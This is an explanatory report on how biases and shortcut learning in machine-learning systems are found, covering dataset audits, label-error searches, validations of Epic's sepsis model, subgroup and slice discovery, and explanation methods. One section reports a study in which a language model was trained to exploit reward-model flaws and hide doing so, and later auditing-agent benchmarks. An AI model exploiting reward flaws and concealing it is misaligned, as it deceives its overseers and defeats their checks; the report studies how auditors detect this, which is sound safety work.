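Data AUDIT's experiments with artificial marks support the idea behind the two measures. Pavlak and colleagues tried 36 combinations of marks and strengths of association. Their test classified 32 as detectable, and the other four involved light image compression that had almost no effect on the models. Among marks with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally did more damage when the researchers inverted the pattern.

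Drenkow and colleagues also audited two kinds of data without images. In doctors' notes, the three tasks involved recognising stigmatising language about patients, and medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of them. Race and sex may still matter, since all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records, where the task was to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A missing value may reflect how staff work as well as how ill the patient is.

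### Unrecorded attributes and unused shortcuts

G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded. ICT&health reports that one of the two clinics often placed a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. The ISIC audit could not test for this because its data had no column for rulers. Pavlak and colleagues could rank rulers and ink marks in HAM10000 after adding other researchers' metadata to the original records. The ISIC audit also excluded images with any missing attribute, so it could not have found a link between missing records and cancer, similar to the links with missing records in the intensive-care data.

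An attribute that never varies has a utility of zero. If every image came from one scanner, knowing the scanner would reveal nothing about the label, so the audit would show no risk. The driving data from Pittsburgh would pass for the same reason, although the car might fail in another city. An audit can find associations inside a dataset, but developers still have to compare the dataset with the places where they plan to use the system.

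The method also requires labels and a table of attributes. The web text that developers use to train language models usually comes with neither.

An attribute can score high on both measures without being a shortcut. Age had some utility in the skin data, and a doctor would also consider a patient's age when judging a lesion. Ventilator use was highly detectable in the intensive-care records, and it is a real sign of severe illness. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave it to medical experts to decide which attributes are shortcuts.

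A model may not use a shortcut even if the data contains one. What it learns depends partly on the loss function and training algorithm, which an audit of the data does not examine. The researchers looked for traces of the attributes inside a network they had trained to recognise malignant lesions. They could identify the year of collection from its internal values almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. The network had kept this information but may not have based its diagnoses on it. To find out whether a model uses an attribute, developers have to change the attribute and see whether the trained model's answers change.

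### Searching for wrong labels

The checks described so far treat the labels as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) searched for labeling mistakes in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. It estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set.

The method, confident learning, looks for labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. A model first gives each example a probability for every class, without having trained on that example. For each class *j*, the method then sets a threshold *tⱼ*, the average probability of *j* among the examples labelled *j*. If an example has a different label but its probability of *j* is at least *tⱼ*, the method flags it. People then check the flagged examples, and in this study about half had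 wrong labels.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 500 of them ill, suppose first that doctors mislabel a random 10% of both the ill and the healthy. A model that recognises the signs of illness will give ill patients a 90% probability of being ill and healthy patients 10%, because those are the proportions in the records. The patients labelled "ill" are 450 who are ill and 50 who are healthy, so the threshold is

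*t = (450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.82*

The model gives an ill patient labelled "healthy" a 0.9 probability of being ill, which is above the threshold, so the search flags the label. It flags healthy patients labelled "ill" in the same way. It finds all 100 mistakes and flags no correct labels. Real models are less accurate, so a real search can miss some mistakes and flag some correct labels.

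The search fails when the 100 mistakes are instead all the ill members of one group, wrongly labelled healthy. If the model can recognise the group, it learns to predict that all its members are healthy. Its predictions then match the wrong labels, so the search flags none of them.

The result can be worse if the doctors correctly recorded a few of these patients as ill, say ten of the 100. The model then gives all 100 a 90% probability of being healthy. If the average probability for patients labelled "healthy" is lower, perhaps 86%, the search flags the ten correct diagnoses as suspected mistakes. A second doctor with the same habits might confirm these supposed errors, and the developers would then delete the group's only correct labels.

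## What can be found by testing the trained system before release?

Developers can run a trained model on cases of their choice and see what it does, rather than guess from the training data what it might learn. They usually use a held-out test set, but it has the same biases as the training data. They can also use cases from other sources, group the cases differently or ask people to look for failures, but they may lack what each of these methods requires.

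| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Cases with known outcomes from another place or time | Shortcuts and label errors that both places share |
| Silent trial | A connection to live cases, and time for outcomes to appear | How staff will respond to the system |
| Subgroup tests | A record of who belongs to each group, and enough cases in each | Small groups and groups nobody recorded |
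| Automatic subgroup discovery | Labelled examples that include some of the failures | Failures that the examples do not contain |
| Guided search | People who can supply the right answers | Scattered errors, and errors the recorded features cannot describe |
| Blind audit | A model with a planted fault, and auditors who do not know what it is | How auditors would do on other kinds of fault |

### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

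A well-known external validation of a medical AI system concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

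Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63 when researchers tested the model on patients at the university's own hospital. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, including 2,552 with sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, while alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the cases. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the stays with an alert.

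The new hospital explains only part of the lower score. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that the model had in effect learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. His team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another outside test that kept a definition based on diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The comparison is rough because the hospitals differed, but it suggests that an outside test can reproduce the developer's result if it labels sepsis as the developer did.

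Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing more closely in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
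| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Before any such order, it ranked patients slightly worse than chance. The model also has less information about a patient early in a stay, which may explain some of this poor performance.

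Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each health system trains it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right this time.

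| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A hospital that copied another's cut-off could get very different results. At Michigan, an alert at a score of 14 would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and Emory's higher cut-off of 37 would catch fewer there. The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients, and the researchers excluded them, so Michigan's AUC leaves out almost a third of its sepsis cases.

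Epic says that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. By then, outside tests of the first version had found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits in which the first version's performance also varied among nine hospitals. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will perform well at another.

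### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. The developers store its predictions and compare them with what happens later. This tests the system on current patients and on data as they arrive, without putting anyone at risk from its mistakes.

Keeping the scores hidden also protects the labels. Wong and colleagues used the common Sepsis-3 definition, which counts a patient as having sepsis if an organ deteriorates around the time clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. Suppose a visible alert goes off for 100 patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, and doctors respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics for 20 of them. Those 20 patients now meet the definition, so 20 false alarms enter the records as correct predictions. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because staff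 could see the new version's alerts. They consider a large effect unlikely, since the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and the hospitals already used alerts from the first version.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the second version's scores from clinicians when they ran it at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in 2024. They trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits, then stored its scores for 198,494 new ones. At the cut-off that best balanced misses against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. About one in nine alerts was correct. Half of the correct alerts came at least 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

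The result also depended on which definition of sepsis the researchers used. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition they had used to train the model), 0.94 under the definition behind hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under one that public health officials use for surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The patients and the model's scores were the same each time, so more data would not have shown which AUC to believe; that depends on what the hospital decides it wants to predict.

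A silent trial still relies on recorded outcomes. Under Sepsis-3, a patient whose infection nobody treated counts as not having sepsis, and a bank that silently tested a lending model would still face the selective labels problem. A silent trial also cannot show whether staff will follow the system's errors, as clinicians did with the biased pneumonia models. Dutta and colleagues warn that good statistical results in a silent trial do not establish that the system benefits patients.

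### Subgroup tests

Developers can calculate the same scores separately for each group of patients, but the results become less certain as the groups shrink. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of *s* in a group with *m* ill members. The 95% margin of error is roughly

*1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / m)*

If the sensitivity is 80%, the margin of error is 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 ill members of the group, 7.8 points with 100 and about 16 points with 25. The margin depends on how many members are ill, which may be a small fraction of the group's size. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham illustrates this.

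| Group | Visits | Sepsis cases | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 138,082 | 4,520 | 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Black | 23,709 | 495 | 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Asian | 6,940 | 209 | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.92 |
| Multiracial or other | 2,268 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Obstetric admissions | 1,397 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The interval widens down the table until the last row, where it narrows sharply because there is only one sepsis case. An AUC of 0.80 there means only that this patient scored higher than 80% of the others. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the same data and measures how much the result varies. Every sample that includes a sepsis case contains the same patient, so the result hardly varies, even though the next sepsis patient could score very differently. The surveillance definition also gave one case among the obstetric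 admissions, with an AUC of 0.04 and an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. In both cases, the narrow interval makes the AUC look more precise than it is.

Errors often affect people with a particular combination of traits, and each trait added to the combination leaves fewer cases to test. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, so the 5,832 sepsis cases would average fewer than six per combination. A developer who tested all 1,024 at the usual 5% significance level would also expect about 50 false alarms.

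Testing a large group separately can reveal a weakness that the overall figure hides. About three-quarters of the sepsis cases were in patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department. The AUC in that group was only 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. As with the pooled pneumonia scores, easy comparisons raised the overall figure. In this case, they were between seriously ill inpatients and people the emergency department sent home.

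Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no large differences beyond those expected from each group's rate of sepsis. This is reassuring about those four traits, but the comparison could not reveal a failure in a group that the hospitals had not recorded.

### Automatic discovery of failing subgroups

Some programs look for groups of cases on which a system performs poorly, without needing a list of traits to check. Researchers call these groups slices and the task slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely cited program that works in three steps.

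Domino first uses a network such as CLIP to convert each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP has learned from captioned pictures to give similar embeddings to images and text with similar meanings, such as a photograph of a snowy street and the words "a snowy street".

It then sorts the pictures into groups. Let *z* be a picture's embedding, *y* its label and *ŷ* the tested model's answer. Domino assumes that each group *j* has its own typical embeddings, labels and answers, and adjusts the groups to make the whole dataset as probable as possible. Each picture contributes

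*log Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ*

The terms for *y* and *ŷ* favour groups in which the model makes the same kind of mistake, such as calling dogs cats. The term for *z* favours groups of pictures that look alike. *γ* sets how much mistakes count relative to appearance.

Finally, Domino names each group. If one group consists of white dogs that the model mislabelled, Domino averages their embeddings and subtracts the average for all dogs. The difference should represent whiteness, and Domino picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

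Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 cases where they knew which group the model failed on. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some contradicted a shortcut the model had learned. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the right name for the group first in roughly 35% to 41% of cases. But where the model had learned a shortcut, a much simpler method that just sorted photographs by type of error did better than Domino's grouping step, probably because a strong shortcut causes most of the errors of a given type, so little further sorting is needed.

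Domino works without access to the model's internals, but it needs correct labels and a dataset that already contains the failures. If the model repeats a mistake in the labels, its output counts as correct, and Domino has no error to group. Its embeddings are learned from captioned pictures on the web and may also be biased. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security.

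A list of groups is also of little use until someone works out what the pictures in each group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can do this. They trained a model to recognise everyday objects and collected groups of pictures from Domino, another program called PlaneSpot, and a random selection of the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 pictures from each group and described where they thought the model failed, for instance on broccoli on a pizza. The researchers then found pictures that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

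| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The researchers dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching pictures for each. The percentages therefore leave out the rarest groups, where hidden failures are especially likely.

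Descriptions that fitted the pictures well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two programs. Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. It then misses 30 of 100 stop signs pictured in snow, and a program that looks for errors may put 20 of those pictures in one group. A person looking at the group would probably conclude that snow causes the errors, although the model does no worse in snow than elsewhere.

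People also disagreed about the same pictures. Three students described each group, and for the groups from the two programs, all three descriptions were equivalent in only 25% of cases and all different in 30%. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise developers to check each suspicion on new pictures before spending money on a remedy. In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a program that helps with part of this checking. A user who suspects that grass is misleading a model can mark patches of grass in several pictures, and the program measures how closely grass is associated with each class and with the model's mistakes.

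### Guided search for confident errors

Slice discovery starts with labelled data, but a company that deploys a model often has many cases and few of them labelled. Checking the cases the model is least certain about would find errors it makes when uncertain, but would miss those it makes with high confidence.

The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues searches only among the confident answers. It needs the cases, the model's outputs and a person who can give the right answer for a limited number of them. A program first divides the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, each with a short description. The search then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts. The program asks the person to check one case from each group, and after that it always picks the group with the highest value of

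*ū + √(2 ln N / n)*

Here *ū* is the average reward from the group so far, *n* is the number of cases the person has checked in that group, and *N* is the number checked in all groups. The reward for finding an error is 1, minus a small amount for the effort of checking. The second term is larger for groups that the person has hardly checked.

Suppose a person has checked 20 pictures that a model confidently labelled "cat". Leaving out the charge for effort, the values are:

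| Group | Checked | Errors found | *ū* | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.59 |
| White cats | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Brown animals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The next picture comes from the brown animals, because one correct answer is not enough to rule the group out. If further checks find no errors there, the group's total falls and the search returns to the white dogs. The full method also gives less weight to older results as a group runs out of unchecked cases, since the errors they revealed are no longer among the cases left to check.

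The researchers planted biases in several datasets. They trained one model on the black dogs and non-black cats from the earlier example. They removed some kinds of negative or subjective sentences from the training data of two text datasets. They also trained a model on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. In each case, the person could check 20% of the model's confident answers.

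On the animal pictures, the method scored higher than checking at random or checking the least certain answers. It also did better than two methods that looked for pictures unlike the training data, even though only they had access to that data. It concentrated on white Chihuahuas and brown dogs and soon largely stopped checking white cats. The rule for choosing groups did better than the alternatives on three of the four datasets, and slightly worse than one of them on the book reviews.

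These biases suited the method because removing a whole type of example produces clustered errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that no search of this kind can do better than random checking unless the recorded features distinguish the errors from other cases. For example, if loan applicants' records do not mention which branch handled the application, the program cannot form a group for a branch with faulty data. The 20% budget could also be a burden in practice, since it would mean 10,000 checks for 50,000 confident answers.

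Attenberg and colleagues relied entirely on paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong, with a larger bonus when the classifier was more confident in its error. People can use knowledge that no dataset contains. The method works for web pages because anyone can find or write one, but a hospital could hardly ask the public for X-rays that its model might misclassify.

### Blind audits of language models

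The public can write prompts for a language model too, but the number of possible prompts is unlimited and many faults have no single wrong answer to look for. Researchers test whether auditors can find such a fault by planting one without telling the auditors what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found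 the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

The exercise cannot show which kind of access mattered more, because the fourth team had neither. The task was also easier than finding ordinary data bias. Unlike a biased set of hiring records, the training data contained documents that described the flaws in plain words, so a team could find the flaws by searching the text.

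Later work used AI agents as auditors. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) gave an agent the same problem, and the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined findings from many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts, while tools for examining the model's internals helped less than separate tests had suggested. This differs from the 2025 exercise with human teams, perhaps because an agent can read far more answers than a human team can in three days.

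In the benchmark, models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Data bias resembles the harder case because models learn it from examples.

### Are algorithms easier to examine than people?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. A recruiter who rejects a woman may not know whether he would have hired a man with the same record, and may not tell the truth if he does. An investigator can rerun an algorithm's decision with only the applicant's sex changed, as often as they like, which is impossible with a recruiter. The argument depends on rules that require companies to keep their training data and let others examine it.

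Without such rules, secrecy can cancel the advantage. McKnight's Senior Living quotes the Michigan researchers on the "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents" that accompany commercial medical models. The researchers could test Epic's model because their hospital was a customer, but a patient or a rival researcher could not have. Singh called for more oversight of such software and more open models that outsiders can test.

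The difficulty of testing depends on the question. Paired tests, like those of the language models, can show whether a model treats men and women differently even if the investigator does not know which answer is right. The argument was about this kind of question. To find out whether a model misses sepsis, the investigator needs to know who had sepsis. Querying the model takes almost no time or money, but each right answer may require a doctor's time or months of waiting, and the people who supply the answers may share the model's bias.

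Being able to query a system easily is also of limited use to testers who do not know what to ask. The fourth team in the Anthropic exercise had three days to question the model and still did not find the model's objective. The commercial program that underestimated Black patients' needs would have passed any number of tests of how well it predicted cost.

The same obstacles usually apply even more strongly to testing people. No hospital could have one doctor assess 198,494 visits without the assessments affecting care, or compare that doctor with an earlier version. But a single model can repeat an error in every hospital that buys it, far beyond the patients of any one doctor. When the Michigan results appeared in 2021, Epic's first sepsis model had been on the market for about three years and hundreds of hospitals were using it.

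## Do explanations of a model's decisions reveal what it relies on?

Explanations can reveal a shortcut, but mostly to people who already suspect it. Testers often don't know what to test for. A post hoc explanation could help them if it showed what the model used and a person noticed something odd. Explanations are therefore most useful when they reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Confirming a suspicion is less valuable, because developers who suspect a cue can often change it and see whether the model's answers change.

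### The horse classifier

An early success made explanations popular. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) described an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain how such heat maps work. The method takes the model's score for an answer and divides it among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If neuron *i* contributes *zᵢⱼ* to neuron *j*, and neuron *j* has a share *Rⱼ*, then

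*Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ*

Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, and one neuron contributes 8 and another contributes 2. If the first neuron gets three-quarters of its input from the corner of the picture and the second gets none from there, the corner's share is 6. The shares in each layer still add up to 10. On the heat map, the corner would be the brightest area.

A heat map of a horse picture without a tag might look reasonable, so a developer who checked only a few pictures could miss the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced SpRAy, a program that computes heat maps for many pictures and groups similar heat maps together. A person then looks at each group and judges whether the model is using a sensible cue.

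The horse example shows that explanations can expose a shortcut, but not how often they miss one. To measure that, researchers have to plant shortcuts and test whether people who don't know about them can find them.

### Heat maps, concept scores and influential examples

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment with three kinds of explanation. They computed heat maps in four ways, all based on how the model's output responds to small changes in each pixel.

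For concept scores, a user supplies some examples that contain a concept, such as a stripe, and some that do not. A program finds the direction *v* that separates the two sets in the network's internal vectors. For an image with internal vector *a*, the model's sensitivity to the concept is

*S = ∇f(a) · v*

where *f* is the score for a class and ∇*f(a)* is its slope. A positive *S* means that making the image slightly more like the concept raises the score. The method can only score concepts that somebody has thought to supply.

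The last kind of explanation ranks training examples by how much they influenced the model's answer in a given case. A developer might notice if the most influential X-rays all carry the same hospital's tag.

The researchers trained models to judge a patient's stage of development from hand X-rays, and also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned this shortcut, they added the same signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever signal was added.

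They then measured how similar the heat maps were under different conditions, on a scale where 1 means identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays with a hospital tag:

| Heat maps compared | Three of the methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
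| Faulty model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |

In the first row, a developer who knows about the tag looks at images that contain it, and the maps mark it. But in the last row, the maps also partly mark the tag when the model ignores it, which is a false alarm. On the dog photographs, one method's maps matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

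The middle row covers a developer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. High similarity in this row means that the faulty model's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, although the similarity was weak on the paper's own scale for three of the four methods. The two models' maps therefore did differ, but a developer usually has only one model and can't make that comparison. A map of an untagged image also can't point to the tag, because the image doesn't contain it.

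Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers scored only ordinary medical concepts, they could not tell the faulty model from the normal one. The influence rankings exposed a shortcut only when the researchers started from an image that contained it. Even someone who knew about the blurred background had trouble detecting it with heat maps or concept scores.

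### The study of 200 users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told |
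|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been told about shortcuts did not reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only people who saw concept scores rejected it, and only when the shortcut was visible. The faulty model's rating stayed at 4 among people who were told about shortcuts but saw no explanation.

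The explanations did lower the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 among people who had not been told, a drop the paper marks as statistically significant. Heat maps and concept scores did this without lowering the median for the normal model. But 3 is still the middle of the scale, and a hospital that got this rating from its engineers might well go ahead with the system. The result fits the trial in which heat maps failed to protect clinicians from biased diagnoses.

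### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information than people can get from them. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each type, then had to judge, from one explanation at a time, whether the other 60 models relied on the shortcut. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

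| Explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise over the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Influential examples | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |

These figures come from simple drawings of shapes. The classifier often succeeded even on pictures without the shortcut. For such pictures in the affected class, accuracy was between 84% and 94% with heat maps and influential examples. Cardozo and colleagues also note that Adebayo's measures use different units for each kind of explanation, which makes them hard to compare.

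This reply shows that the information exists, but not that a developer could use it. The classifier needed 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into faulty and normal, and all the faulty ones had the same fault. A company that has only one model and doesn't know what is wrong with it couldn't train such a classifier.

### Patterns across a whole dataset

Like SpRAy, newer methods combine the explanations of many cases so that a person need not examine them one by one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which compares three models. Suppose a hospital suspects that a model for detecting fluid around the lungs relies on the patient's sex. The developers train a second model for the same task on data balanced by sex, and a third to predict sex. They divide the images into regions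 and rank the regions by their importance to each model across the test set.

If the suspect model relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's in ways that the balanced model does not explain. A partial correlation measures this. Let *r* be the ordinary correlation between two rankings, with *T* for the tested model, *S* for the sex model and *B* for the balanced one. Then

*r(T, S | B) = [r(T, S) − r(T, B) r(S, B)] / √[(1 − r(T, B)²)(1 − r(S, B)²)]*

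With *r(T, S)* = 0.7, *r(T, B)* = 0.6 and *r(S, B)* = 0.5, the result is about 0.58, which supports the suspicion. If *r(T, S)* were only 0.3, the result would be zero, because the balanced model would account for all of the resemblance.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations rose and fell with the strength of the bias in the training data. The method works even when people cannot see the cue, as with race in medical images. But developers must already suspect that the model relies on sex, and they need a record of every patient's sex. Two models can use the same region for different reasons, so a correlation does not prove that the model relies on sex.

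Because OSCAR averages across images, it can miss a shortcut whose position varies from image to image. If a cue is on the left in half the images and on the right in the other half, neither side may stand out. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a map for each image and groups images with similar maps. In five datasets, the groups had different error rates, so an auditor could start with the group that had the highest rate. This version also needs a known attribute, such as sex, as a starting point.

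A method for sound recordings comes closer to finding shortcuts that nobody named. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. Their program silences short stretches of a clip to find the parts that most affect the classifier's answer, and keeps the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in those parts. A language model then looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips, and keeps those shared by at least three of the six models.

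The scores below average the share of target clips and the share of other clips that each classifier got right.

| Target and accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Main descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
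| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so they had learned to use it as a shortcut. The program named three of these shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". The dog classifier had not learned to use the planted clock sound, and the program correctly did not mention it. But a person would still have had to work out that the "sneezing" the program reported was probably a small dog's high-pitched bark.

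The program also described a "beep" in applause clips without laughter. Half of those 30 clips had music-related labels, and music that the program had cut off abruptly may have sounded like a beep. Bolaños and colleagues count this as a sign that the method can find unexpected shortcuts. It would be a good example if the classifier used music to recognise applause, but they did not test this by removing the music.

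### Finding and correcting shortcuts with little data

Hospitals often have few examples of the cases that contradict a shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy and several ways to correct a model under these conditions. For four image tasks, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, and made the shortcut agree with the label 98% of the time in one or both classes. This left only eight training images and two validation images in each group that contradicted the shortcut. They also used a real dataset of ovarian follicles, in which size is a misleading sign of maturity.

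SpRAy sorted the images accurately only when the shortcut was the brightness of the background in artificial pictures of squares. SpRAy produced no usable groups when the shortcut was the sex of the person in the photograph. For a watermark that was faint in some pictures and bold in others, only 20% of the images that SpRAy put into one of the rare groups belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers sorted the images by hand, using plots of the heat maps. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have got the same results.

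But SpRAy also found patterns that the researchers had not planted. In tissue images from one hospital, it grouped pictures with a black bar across them, all of which happened to be among the healthy samples. In the celebrity photographs, it grouped people by background colour instead of sex. Developers need discoveries like these, although the researchers did not test how much the models relied on either cue. The black bar also made it harder for SpRAy to detect the shortcut the researchers were looking for, a colour difference between two hospitals' images.

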